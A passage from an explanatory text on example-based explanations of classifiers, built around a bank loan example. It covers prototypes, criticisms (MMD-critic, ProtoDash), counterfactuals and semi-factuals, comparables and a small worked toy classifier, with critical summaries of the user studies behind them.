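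The penalty for wrong covering makes the method less likely to choose cases close to the decision boundary. This is sensible if the aim is to summarise the two classes, but it is unfortunate for the officer, because she would have learned more about the cut-off from the refusal at 29,000 than from any other refusal.

### Matching the data and adding criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset. Its method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data, then adds criticisms, cases that the prototypes represent badly.

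MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections of points are. It uses a kernel k(x, z), a similarity score that is usually one for identical cases and falls towards zero as they move apart. The squared discrepancy between the data and the prototypes is

MMD² = A − 2B + C

where A is the average similarity between two cases in the data, B is the average similarity between a case and a prototype, and C is the average similarity between two prototypes. The choice of prototypes doesn't affect A, so the method looks for a set with a high value of 2B − C. Good prototypes resemble many cases but don't resemble each other.

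MMD-critic also searches greedily, but the 63% guarantee applies only under strict conditions on the kernel. According to Jitkrittum, one of Kim and colleagues' conditions is that the similarity between two different cases is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself, where n is the number of cases. For a thousand applications, this is about one billionth. A steep enough kernel meets the condition, but then each applicant resembles only herself and the kernel no longer shows who is typical. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the greedy search may still work well with an ordinary kernel.

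To find criticisms, the method computes for each case x

w(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

This is the witness function. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) had used it to find where a statistical model misrepresents its data. A high value means the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a strongly negative one means they over-represent it. MMD-critic selects cases where w(x) is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

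Suppose similarity falls linearly from one, for equal incomes, to zero for incomes 10,000 or more apart. The best three prototypes for the nine applicants are then 18,000, 32,000 and 56,000 (or equally 58,000 for the last). The applicant with 45,000 is similar only to himself, so his average similarity is 1/9 to the data and zero to the prototypes. This gives w = 0.11, the largest value among the applicants who aren't prototypes, so he is the first criticism. The refused applicant with 29,000 has w = 0.03 because the prototype at 32,000 is close by, even though f gives the two applicants different labels.

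*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, 2017) extends the method by weighting each prototype by its importance. The prototypes with the lowest weights serve as the criticisms. *ProtoDash* also works with a much wider range of kernels.

### A pilot with four people

Kim and colleagues tested their examples on four men. Each question showed six groups of images, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new image that belonged to one of the groups. The participant had to say which group, as quickly and accurately as possible. In one condition he saw 100 images of each species. In the other three he saw a smaller selection, made up of prototypes, of prototypes and criticisms, or of random images, with the same number of images in each of the three. Every participant went through all four conditions in a balanced order and answered 21 questions, the first three of them for practice. Jitkrittum reproduces the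 results:

| Images shown | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The four men gave 72 scored answers, or about 18 per condition. The advantage of adding criticisms therefore amounts to about two answers, and participants also took longer when they saw criticisms. The gap between prototypes and random images is larger, but with four people it is only suggestive. Kim and colleagues call the study preliminary and say they want to run a larger one.

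In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer notes that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the pilot didn't include. Another says that selecting criticisms looks much like selecting outliers, yet the paper doesn't compare its method with any outlier method. The pilot also had no classifier. Participants learned to recognise the groups in an image collection, so their scores don't show whether prototypes help people predict f.

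### Explaining the model or only the data

Whether prototypes explain f depends on where the bank looks for them. If it runs k-medoids on the raw applications, f plays no part in the selection, as when the bank finds similar examples by raw distance. Poché and colleagues say that most prototype methods work this way and give an overview of the data. The officer can still find a weakness in f from the labels it gives the prototypes, for example if it refuses a typical applicant who would obviously repay.

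The bank can instead select prototypes within each class that f predicts, for example by looking for typical cases among all the applicants f approves. A different classifier would then usually lead to different prototypes. But the distance between raw applications still doesn't separate differences that affect f's predictions from those that don't. If approved applicants vary mainly in age, the officer may see a typical young applicant and a typical old one, even if f never uses age.

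A third option is to measure distance in the internal representation of f, such as the last hidden layer of a neural network. A random forest is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. For this kind of model, Karolczak, in *Explainable AI*, defines the distance between two inputs as the share of trees that sort them into different final branches. If two applicants end up in the same branch in two trees out of three, their distance is one third. Age can affect this distance only if some tree uses age.

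Yampolsky and colleagues compared forest distances with ordinary distance on five datasets. They chose prototypes by k-medoids, gave each test case the class of its nearest prototype and computed an F1 score, a measure of accuracy between zero and one. The average score was 0.68 with ordinary distance and 0.78 with the best forest distance. On a set of investment funds, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.55.

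However, these scores measure agreement with the true labels, not with the labels the forest gives. On German credit data, the prototypes scored 0.68 and the forest 0.67. Yampolsky and colleagues count it in favour of prototypes that they sometimes beat the forest while needing much less computation. But beating the forest is a problem if the prototypes are meant to explain it, because they must then disagree with it on some cases, and someone who uses them to predict the forest will get those cases wrong.

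The internal distance also makes the prototypes harder to interpret, because the officer sees the applications but not the distances between them. Two applicants whom f treats as nearly identical may look quite different to her, and she has to guess what they have in common.

### Classifiers that use prototypes themselves

Some classifiers work by comparing inputs with prototypes, which avoids the problem of matching prototypes to a model. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with parts of images. It compares patches of a new image with each of its prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight that links the prototype to a class, and adds up the results. According to Karolczak, such a network usually learns artificial parts first, then replaces each with the closest real part from the training images, and finally readjusts the weights.

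The prototypes of such a network determine its answers. But ProtoPNet can't explain the bank's existing classifier f, so to use it the bank would have to replace f with a new classifier.

The officer may also misunderstand the network's comparison. As with similar examples, she may think that two pictures match in colour when the network matched their shapes. She would then wrongly expect the same shape in another colour to get a low score.

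Nauta and colleagues reply to this objection with a method called "This Looks Like That, Because". As Poché and colleagues explain, it changes one characteristic of the image at a time, such as hue or shape, and records how much the similarity score changes. If changing the hue barely affects the score and changing the shape affects it a lot, the network was comparing shapes. This answers the objection only for the characteristics someone thought to test. The objection's main point still stands, because the person now needs a statement about features in addition to the examples.

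Karolczak describes a similar aid for ordinary classifiers. It finds the prototype nearest to the query and highlights the features that matter for both. The highlighting depends on estimates of feature importance, though. Karolczak showed a colleague importance scores for a model, and the colleague said they made no sense and a better model was needed. A week later Karolczak showed him scores for the same model from a different estimation method, and the colleague was delighted with the model.

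### Which features matter and where the class ends

A typical approved applicant is usually typical in every respect. She has a job, a home and some savings, and her application doesn't show which of these f requires. An approved applicant without a home, like Ana earlier, would rule out "approve homeowners". But if most approved applicants are homeowners, a prototype will probably be one too.

Prototypes also don't show where the class ends, because typical cases lie where there are many people, and that has no fixed relation to where the label changes. Suppose the officer has seen the refusal at 18,000 and the approval at 34,000, and assumes that f treats each applicant like the nearest prototype. She predicts approval for everyone above the midpoint, 26,000, and is wrong about all applicants between 26,000 and 30,000. If the bank had richer customers and its lowest approved prototype earned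 80,000, she would put the cut-off at 49,000, even though f would be the same.

Criticisms help more with the features than with the boundary. An approved applicant without a home is unusual, so she has a fair chance of becoming a criticism, and she shows that f doesn't insist on a home. One participant in the pilot said something similar, that criticisms made it easier to find the defining features in the typical images. But a criticism may be unusual in five ways at once, and then it is harder to learn from. (Other researchers have a language model write a rule from the prototypes, so that the person no longer has to guess the features.)

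Criticisms fall near the boundary only by chance. The first criticism among the nine applicants was the approval at 45,000, which is 15,000 above the cut-off. The refusal at 29,000 scored lower because it was close to a prototype, although that prototype had the opposite label. The bank could stop an approval from representing a refusal by setting the kernel to zero for any two cases that f labels differently. Kim and colleagues tried this variant with true labels. The method would still favour regions that the prototypes represent poorly over regions near the boundary.

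Yampolsky and colleagues found two prototypes for handwritten fours and nines, one for each digit. These classified almost every case correctly, and the paper suggests that a global explanation may not need criticisms in this case. Looking at one clear four and one clear nine shows a person what the digits look like, which she already knew, but not at what point f starts to classify a badly written four as a nine.

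### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, present ProtoScore, a benchmark that rates prototypes on nine measures from zero to one and averages them. It is designed for classifiers with built-in prototypes, and it needs access to their internal representation. The measure closest to faithfulness is correctness:

correctness = (number of cases x for which f(x) = f(p(x))) / (number of cases)

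where p(x) is the prototype assigned to x. This is the faithfulness of a learner who gives every case the label of its prototype. It assumes that she can tell which prototype belongs to which case, but the benchmark assigns them by internal distances that she doesn't see. The measure can also be high for a dull reason. A classifier that labelled every case "normal" would get a perfect score with any prototypes at all.

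Input completeness is closer to coverage. The benchmark divides the data into clusters and measures the share that have a prototype nearer to the cluster's centre than the average case. Another measure gives shorter explanations higher scores, and it falls from 0.79 for four prototypes to about 0.5 for ten.

Monke and colleagues tried the benchmark on ECG200, a collection of normal and abnormal heartbeats. They trained five models with each of two methods, MAP and MSP, and always used four prototypes.

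| | Correctness | Input completeness | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, all five models | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| MSP, first three models | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| MSP, other two models | 0.86 and 0.96 | 0.20 and 0.00 | 0.64 and 0.61 |

In three of the MSP models, every heartbeat got the same label as its prototype, but no cluster had a representative prototype. Prototypes can therefore predict the model's labels perfectly and still be atypical. All the MAP models rank ahead on the total score, because it gives correctness the same weight as each of the eight other measures. Someone who wants to know what f does should probably look at correctness first and use the total only to choose between prototypes that are about equally correct. Monke and colleagues recommend looking at the individual scores.

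The benchmark also excludes methods that place prototypes near the decision boundary, on the grounds that such cases don't represent the data. This exclusion follows from the definition of a prototype, but it means a high score can't show that people will learn where the boundary is. Monke and colleagues leave it to user studies to test whether the prototypes make sense to people and suit their needs.

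### Typical cases or important ones

Typical cases may also leave out the rare events that people most want to know about. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) chooses examples by importance instead. It explains models that forecast a time series, such as a patient's blood pressure, rather than classifiers. The user supplies functions that score the importance of each stretch of the series, for instance by whether the pressure rises steadily or leaves the normal range. The method repeatedly shortlists the highest-scoring stretches and adds to the summary the one that differs most from those already chosen, until the summary is long enough.

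In a test on 1,000 artificial series with four types of event, each method chose six examples. Those from INSIGHTS included all four types, those from ProtoDash three, a random selection one, and those from MMD-critic none. With ten examples, ProtoDash also included all four. The comparison somewhat favours INSIGHTS, because its scoring functions detect trends, sudden changes and values out of range, and the events were of similar kinds. A bank that doesn't know what is important about f couldn't supply such functions.

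The difference was smaller when people used the examples. Eini Porat and colleagues showed 103 participants six examples of a model that forecast share prices by roughly repeating the last price. Each participant then tried four times to pick that model's forecast out of three. Those who had seen examples from INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for ProtoDash; guessing would give 33%. The difference between the two methods could well be due to chance (p = 0.08).

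Three intensive-care doctors also looked at summaries of a model that forecasts heart rate. They found most of the ProtoDash examples useful individually but too similar to one another, and noticed more kinds of behaviour with INSIGHTS. With all the summaries, they said they understood the model's general behaviour but couldn't fully explain particular forecasts without knowing which inputs had mattered.

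## Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different label

A loan officer who sees only a typical approval and a typical refusal has to guess where the label changes. A counterfactual explanation shows her an input close to her query that f labels differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate on automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the model works.

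### Searching the data or generating an input

The simplest way to get a counterfactual is to search the existing cases. The nearest unlike neighbour of a query x is the case x′ in the data that minimises

d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d is a distance. Among the nine applicants of the last section, the refused applicant with an income of 21,000 has the approved one with 32,000 as her nearest unlike neighbour. The cut-off is at 30,000, so this neighbour overstates what she needs by 2,000.

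Nearest unlike neighbours predate the current interest in counterfactuals, but Poché and colleagues found only one method, KLEOR (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), that shows them to people as explanations.

Wachter and colleagues generate a new input instead. Most classifiers calculate a score before they give a label, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. The method looks for the x′ that minimises

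λ · (score(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an input whose score misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the query. When a program trains a model, it holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's settings. Here the settings stay fixed and the program adjusts the input:

1. Start with random values for x′ and a small weight λ.
2. Change x′ little by little to reduce the sum.
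3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and go back to step 2.
4. Repeat from other starting values and keep the best result.

Step 4 is there because the search can get stuck at an input that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. The result may therefore not be the closest counterfactual. A nearest unlike neighbour is the closest only among the cases in the data. Whichever of the two the officer is given, f may still assign some nearer input a different label from the query's.

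The search also needs a score that changes gradually. If f consisted only of two cut-offs, small changes to x′ would have no effect until the label flipped, so they would not show which direction to move x′.

### Which case counts as nearest

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The sum runs over the features k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of the cases from that feature's median. The nine incomes have a median of 32,000 and a median absolute deviation of 13,000. A few extreme incomes would hardly affect the median absolute deviation but could greatly increase a standard deviation.

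Dividing by the deviation can change which counterfactual is nearest, even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose the deviation for debts is 2,000 and an approved applicant has an income of 32,600 and debts of 9,000. She would lose her approval if her debts rose by 1,000 or if her income fell by slightly more than 2,600. The change in debts is smaller in raw figures, but it equals 0.5 deviations, while the change in income equals about 0.2. Her nearest counterfactual is therefore now the one with the lower income.

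The distance also adds up absolute differences instead of squares, which favours changes to few features. Suppose a second bank awards points, and an applicant is ten points short. One deviation of extra income adds five points, and one deviation less debt adds four. With absolute differences, the nearest counterfactual changes only her income, by two deviations or 26,000. With squares, large changes add disproportionately to the distance, so in the nearest counterfactual she earns about 15,900 more and owes about 1,950 less. The combined change is harder to remember, and it doesn't show her that income alone would have been enough.

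Wachter and colleagues show how a bad distance affects counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be average. With plain squared differences, the search gave race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, one student's grade average still rose from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's fell from 3.7 to −1.6. The search tended to change grades because they vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change counted as small. After they scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual grade averages for those two students were 2.9 and 3.5.

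### Requirements that get in each other's way

Poché and colleagues list six properties that people want from counterfactuals:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Validity | f gives the counterfactual a different label from the query |
| Proximity | It is close to the query |
| Sparsity | It differs from the query in few features |
| Plausibility | It could be a real case |
| Diversity | If there are several counterfactuals, they differ from each other |
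| Actionability | The user can specify which features may change |

A counterfactual must be valid by definition, but the other properties are matters of degree and often conflict. The applicant at the second bank had to choose between proximity and sparsity, since the nearest counterfactual by squared distance changed both features. Plausibility can conflict with both, since the nearest real case may be far away and differ in many features.

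Actionability can conflict with the purpose of an explanation. An applicant can't change her age, so a bank might lock that feature and show her only what she can do about her income. This advice is useful to her, but a search with age locked can't reveal whether f would have approved her at a different age. An auditor needs to know that, and should run the search with every feature unlocked.

Diversity conflicts with proximity because every counterfactual after the nearest one has to be at least as far away. DiCE, which Mothilal and colleagues introduced in 2020, balances the two explicitly. As Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, restate it, the method chooses k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k at once by minimising

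(1/k) · Σ miss(c_i) + (λ₁/k) · Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

where miss(c_i) measures how far the model's output for c_i is from the desired one. The diversity term is a determinant calculated from the similarities between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it is 1 − s². Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 get 0.19, and two with a similarity of 0.2 get 0.96. At the second bank, a large enough λ₂ would favour showing one applicant with a higher income and another with lower debts over showing two who differ from each other by a few pounds.

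### How rarely the data contain a good counterfactual

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features. Their example is an app that tells a man he is over the drink-driving limit after drinking six units in an hour. The app could show him someone just like him who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit. If it instead showed him a woman who drank slightly more over three hours on a full stomach, he couldn't tell which of the four differences mattered. Keane and Smyth base the maximum of two features on experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when the items differed in a single feature, but they say it needs more testing with users.

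In one study, researchers paired cases from different classes in 20 commonly used datasets and counted the features that differed. In nearly every dataset, less than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. The highest share was 1.5%, in the blood alcohol dataset. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, hardly any of the 177,000 pairs differed in fewer than five.

These are shares of pairs, but an applicant needs only one good partner among thousands. The count also treats incomes of 29,000 and 29,001 as different. When Keane and Smyth ignored differences of up to about 2% in the abalone data, just over 20% of the cases had a good counterfactual, even though almost none of the 15.6 million pairs were good. The figure for liver disorders was only 4%. The average over five datasets was about 11%, so roughly eight out of nine cases would get no good counterfactual from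 the data.

Their remedy is to reuse the few good pairs. Suppose the archive contains Dana, whom f refused, and Eli, whom f approved, and they differ only in their debts. A new applicant, Fay, resembles Dana and is also refused. The method copies Fay's application, replaces her debts with Eli's and runs f on the copy. If the label is still a refusal, the method tries the debts of other approved applicants, starting with those most similar to Fay, until the label changes or no approved applicants are left.

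Copying from the pair alone raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to just under 94%. In a set of 6,400 wines, 559 good pairs were enough to raise the share from 6% to almost 90%. The new counterfactuals were on average further from their queries than those already in the data, by about 20% after the first step and 10% after the second. When both steps succeeded and the method kept the closer result, the new counterfactuals were on average closer than the existing ones in all five datasets.

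Every value in such a counterfactual comes from a real person, which Keane and Smyth count in favour of its plausibility, but the combination of values is new. If the pair differs in years of work experience, the method could give a 19-year-old someone else's 15 years of work experience. Keane and Smyth used distance as a proxy for usefulness and left tests with users to later work.

### Semi-factuals and the other side of the boundary

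A counterfactual shows only the far side of the decision boundary. The refused applicant with 21,000 learns from her nearest unlike neighbour, who has 32,000, that the label changes somewhere in the 11,000 between them. A semi-factual, which has the same label as the query, can narrow this gap. KLEOR selects the case with the query's label that is most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour, which here is the refused applicant with 29,000. The bank can now tell the first applicant that she would have been refused even with 29,000 but approved with 32,000, which leaves a gap of 3,000.

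Semi-factuals began as a way of making a refusal more convincing. The argument is that if f refused someone with a much better credit score, its refusal of Mary is no surprise. But Aryal and Keane cite an experiment by McCloy and Byrne in which people judged an event to be less of a cause of the outcome after an "even if" statement, and more of a cause after a counterfactual. An applicant who hears only that an income of 29,000 would not have helped may conclude that income doesn't matter. Showing her the counterfactual as well should correct this.

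Aryal and Keane compared eight ways of finding semi-factuals on seven datasets. Four, including KLEOR, used a counterfactual as a guide. Neither these nor the four unguided methods were consistently better. The method with the best average rank was an unguided one that picks a real case sharing many features with the query but with an extreme value for another feature. The comparison doesn't settle which method brackets the boundary best. One of its five measures gives higher scores to semi-factuals farther from the query, whatever the direction, and another favours those well inside the query's class, whereas a bracket needs one at the edge. KLEOR scored worst on robustness in six of the seven datasets, which means that a slight change to the query could lead to a very different semi-factual.

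Even within a narrow bracket, the line from the semi-factual to the counterfactual may cross the decision boundary several times, as Cummins and Bridge pointed out. For all the applicant knows, f switches to approval at 29,500, back to refusal at 30,500 and to approval again at 31,500. The two labels show only that f switches at least once between 29,000 and 32,000. They also don't rule out a pocket of approvals between 21,000 and 29,000, because an even number of switches leaves the labels at both ends the same. The bank can check for extra switches by running f on points along the line, but it will miss any pocket that fits between two of them.

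### What one counterfactual tells the officer

Suppose f refuses an applicant with an income of 29,000 and debts of 3,000. The counterfactual has an income of 30,000 and the same debts. The officer learns that 1,000 more in income would have been enough for this applicant, but she learns nothing about the limit on debts. She might then predict that 1,000 more would also be enough for an applicant with an income of 29,000 and debts of 15,000, but f would still refuse.

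A counterfactual can prove that a feature affects a prediction, but not that the feature has no effect. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race, so on their own they would have suggested that race didn't affect the network's predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference and say that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for finding systematic bias.

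A counterfactual also describes how f behaves when every other feature is held constant, but in practice the other features seldom stay constant. If the applicant finds a better-paid job to earn the extra 1,000, her time with her current employer drops to zero, and f may reject her for that. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual can instead change several variables together, such as income and career, so that it describes something that could really happen. Experiments are needed to find out how well people learn a model's behaviour from counterfactuals.

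### Many counterfactuals for the same decision

Nearly every query has many counterfactuals. If 30,000 is enough, so are 30,010 and 30,020, and choosing the nearest one deals with that. The choice is harder when the counterfactuals are quite different, as for the approved applicant who could lose her approval through lower income or higher debts. If f approves everyone inside a box with ranges for twenty features, an applicant inside it may have forty counterfactuals that each change a single feature. Showing one of them as the reason for the decision would be arbitrary, and a bank that preferred not to discuss postcodes could always choose one about income.

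Wachter and colleagues reply that we don't need to choose only one counterfactual. Each is a true statement about what f would do, and several diverse ones will often be more informative than the nearest one alone. Which ones are relevant depends on the person, for example on what she can change. They also don't expect there to be a single correct distance, because philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching agreement.

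This is a good answer for an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan, because she needs only one workable way to do it. It is less useful to an auditor, because three diverse counterfactuals out of forty still leave out most of the ways the decision could have changed, and the bank chooses the distance measure and the number of counterfactuals. The auditor would do better to choose the features herself and ask for the nearest counterfactual on each.

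### Counterfactuals that look exactly like the query

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For images, the alteration is often too small to see. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". So a search for the nearest counterfactual of a photograph of a barn may well return what looks like the same photograph, now labelled "flagpole". This is a valid counterfactual and extremely close to the original, but a person would learn almost nothing from it about how f distinguishes barns from flagpoles.

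Wachter and colleagues make two points in reply. First, their distance measure favours changes to a few variables, which people can see and describe, whereas attacks usually make tiny changes to many. Second, the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual should come from a possible world as well as a close one. The first point works for a loan application with ten features but is weaker for images, and they themselves cite an attack that changes a single pixel. The second point is the right requirement, but they don't say how to meet it. They accept that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable until researchers can describe what makes an image realistic.

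Six years later, Poché and colleagues found that even the newest image generators did not consistently produce plausible counterfactuals, and that the problem depends partly on the classifier. If a model is robust, so that imperceptible changes don't affect its labels, the same search has to make visible changes and can produce counterfactuals that people understand. For a fragile model, the invisible change is accurate information about f, useful to an engineer who has to defend the model against attacks but not to someone who wants to know what f usually relies on.

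### One summary for many queries

A global counterfactual summary is meant to cover a whole model with changes that work for many queries at once. One kind uses a single change. Of the four refused applicants, with incomes of 15,000, 18,000, 21,000 and 29,000, an extra 9,000 would get two approved and an extra 15,000 would get all four approved. But the applicant with 29,000 needs only 1,000 more, so the change that works for everybody is fifteen times as large as the one she needs.

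Another kind of summary fixes only the direction of the change and lets the size vary by applicant. "More income, between 1,000 and 15,000" covers all four applicants without overstating how much any of them needs. It still fails for people with high incomes and heavy debts, so the summary needs a second direction for them and a condition that determines who belongs to which group.

Each added group widens the coverage and makes the summary look more like a list of rules than a set of examples. With enough groups, it would restate that f requires an income of 30,000 and debts below 10,000. For a complicated classifier, the list would have to stop before it fully described f, and the applicants it left out would likely be unusual. A summary that covers 95% of refusals may therefore be a poor guide to how f treats a small minority.

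### Comparables

Instead of looking for a case just across the boundary, one can start from a real case some way off and explain the difference step by step. Estate agents do this when they value a house. They take recent sales of similar houses, which they call comparables, and adjust each price for the differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, apply the procedure to models that predict a number, such as a price, rather than a label. From each comparable, their method constructs a series of hypothetical cases that lead to the query, usually changing one attribute at a time, and uses the model to estimate how much each change is worth. They call the series a trace. One of their examples starts from a house that sold for $600,000:

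| Change towards the query | Effect | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to the centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable comes to $662,300 after its own adjustments. The method weights the two by their similarity to the query and estimates a price of $620,200.

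The model predicts $504,600 for this house, far from the trace's result of $620,200. One reason for the gap is that the trace starts with a real sale price and takes only the adjustments from the model, so its result combines a market price with model estimates and is not the model's prediction.

The trace is a chain of straight segments that a program fits to the model's predictions along the way. The fit penalises disagreement with those predictions, and also four things that make a trace hard to follow: changing many attributes in one step, changing the same attribute twice, reversing direction, and taking steps of very uneven size. In tests on house prices, stronger penalties for these four made the trace less faithful, though moderate penalties reduced faithfulness only slightly.

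Zhang and colleagues first tested the method without human participants, on data about house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. They compared it with three simpler explanations: unadjusted comparables, a linear regression through the comparables, and comparables adjusted with a simple linear model around each one. The traces came closest to both the true values and the model's predictions, and their adjusted values agreed best across comparables. The linear adjustments came second, and the regression did about as poorly as the unadjusted comparables. Estimates generally improved with more comparables and with closer ones, although closeness made little difference to accuracy for drug sensitivity.

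They then watched 25 students use the explanations while thinking aloud. With unadjusted comparables, some students relied on the nearest one or two. Students without a technical background struggled with the regression. Several liked being able to follow the trace one attribute at a time, but others found it overwhelming, and most kept it collapsed. One said that after a few practice cases he trusted the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the details.

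In the main experiment, 330 participants each saw one of the four explanations for either houses or salaries, with one to four comparables per case. They gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The midpoints of the ranges were closer to the truth with traces than with the other explanations (p < 0.0001), and the ranges were narrower (p = 0.0008). The three simpler explanations did about equally well, so the linear adjustments didn't help people, even though they had done better than raw comparables in the tests without people. Errors fell when participants saw two comparables instead of one, and rose again between three and four. Ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly at the researchers' strict threshold.

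The participants were estimating the true price or salary, not the model's prediction, so this was not a forward simulation. The screen showed an estimate, which was more accurate with traces. A participant could do better just by staying close to that figure, as one of the students had described doing. The experiment is good evidence that traces help people make estimates, but weak evidence that they help people understand the model.

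Zhang and colleagues interviewed five property professionals with an average of six years of valuation experience. The professionals liked small adjustments to one attribute at a time, which matched how they work, and distrusted large ones. One objected that the hypothetical houses have no market price, so building each step on the last might add to the uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method could also explain classifiers, by tracing the probability of a class instead of a price. The order of the steps would then matter a great deal. For example, the comparable might be an approved applicant with an income of 45,000 and debts of 2,000, and the query a refused applicant with an income of 29,000 and debts of 15,000. If the trace changes income first, the approval is lost at that step and the change in debts has no further effect. Changing debts first makes income seem irrelevant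 instead. Both traces are correct about what f does at every step, but an officer who sees only one of them will miss one of the two conditions.

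## Faithfulness and coverage compared on one small classifier

The loan examples used different applicants for each method, so they don't allow a direct comparison. A classifier with only ten possible inputs makes one possible. Its input is a whole number from 1 to 10, and its label is yes or no. The two classifiers in this section don't come from a published study, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

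### One cut-off

Suppose f labels the numbers from 7 to 10 yes and those from 1 to 6 no. The learner knows that f labels everything from some cut-off upward yes, but not where the cut-off is. It could be any of the ten numbers, or f might label nothing yes, so she starts with eleven possible rules. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same class of rules to introduce teaching sets. The smallest teaching set is 6 (no) and 7 (yes). The 6 eliminates every cut-off up to 6, and the 7 eliminates every cut-off above 7, along with the possibility that f labels nothing yes.

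Suppose the teacher uses the medoid of each class as its prototype, meaning the number with the smallest total distance to the others in the class. Among 1 to 6, 3 and 4 tie, and among 7 to 10, 8 and 9 tie. If the teacher shows 3 and 8, a cautious learner still has five possible cut-offs, from 4 to 8. If the teacher shows 4 and 9, she also has five, from 5 to 9.

A nearest-neighbour learner, who gives each number the label of the closest example, always reaches a definite answer. With 3 and 8 as examples, she switches to yes halfway between them, at 5.5, so she gets 6 wrong but the other nine right. With 4 and 9, she switches at 6.5 and gets all ten right. The two pairs tie under the k-medoids formula, so whether she learns the rule perfectly depends on how a program breaks the tie.

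How useful a counterfactual is depends on the query. The counterfactual of 2 is 7, and this pair leaves five possible cut-offs, from 3 to 7. The counterfactual of 6 is also 7, but 6 and 7 together are the teaching set, so they leave only the cut-off at 7.

| Examples | Source | Cut-offs left for a cautious learner | Numbers a nearest-neighbour learner gets right | Average distance from a number to the closest example |
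|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | Teaching set, or 6 with its counterfactual | 1 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 3 and 8 | Prototypes | 5 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 4 and 9 | Prototypes | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 and 7 | 2 with its counterfactual | 5 | 8 | 1.3 |

These counts change if the learner knows how the teacher chose the examples. If 7 is the closest number to 2 with a different label, then every number less than 5 away from 2 must be a no. That covers 1 to 6, so if she knows f has a single cut-off, it has to be 7. If she doesn't know that, a second counterfactual gives her the remaining labels. The closest number to 9 with a different label is 6, so every number less than 3 away from 9 is a yes, which covers 7 to 10. Together, the two counterfactuals give her all ten labels, whatever shape she thinks the rule has. The pair 6 and 7 would give her only two labels, because no other number is less than 1 away from 6. A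 query far from the boundary is therefore better for a learner who can rely on the counterfactual being the closest, and a query right next to it is better for one who can't but knows the form of the rule.

Knowing the selection method can help with prototypes too. The number 3 is a medoid of the no class only if that class ends at 4, 5 or 6, so the cut-off must be 5, 6 or 7. A prototype of 8 implies the same three cut-offs, while 9 implies 7, 8 or 9. A learner who sees 3 and 9 can work out that the cut-off is 7. But she has to know that the data contain each number exactly once, and hardly anyone would do this calculation with real loan applications.

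### Two edges

Now suppose f labels only the numbers from 4 to 7 yes. The learner knows that the yes labels form one unbroken range, and there are 55 such ranges. The teaching set is 3 (no), 4 (yes), 7 (yes) and 8 (no). If the teacher leaves out the 8, the range could end at 7, 8, 9 or 10, so four ranges remain. Four also remain if the teacher instead leaves out any one of the other three examples.

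With one prototype per class, the learner sees an example from only one side of the no class. The medoid of the yes class is 5 or 6. The no class has two separate groups, and its medoid is 3 or 8, the number in either group closest to the yes class. If the teacher shows 3 and 6, fifteen ranges still fit both examples. The nearest-neighbour learner labels everything from 5 upward yes and gets six numbers right, which is no better than answering no every time.

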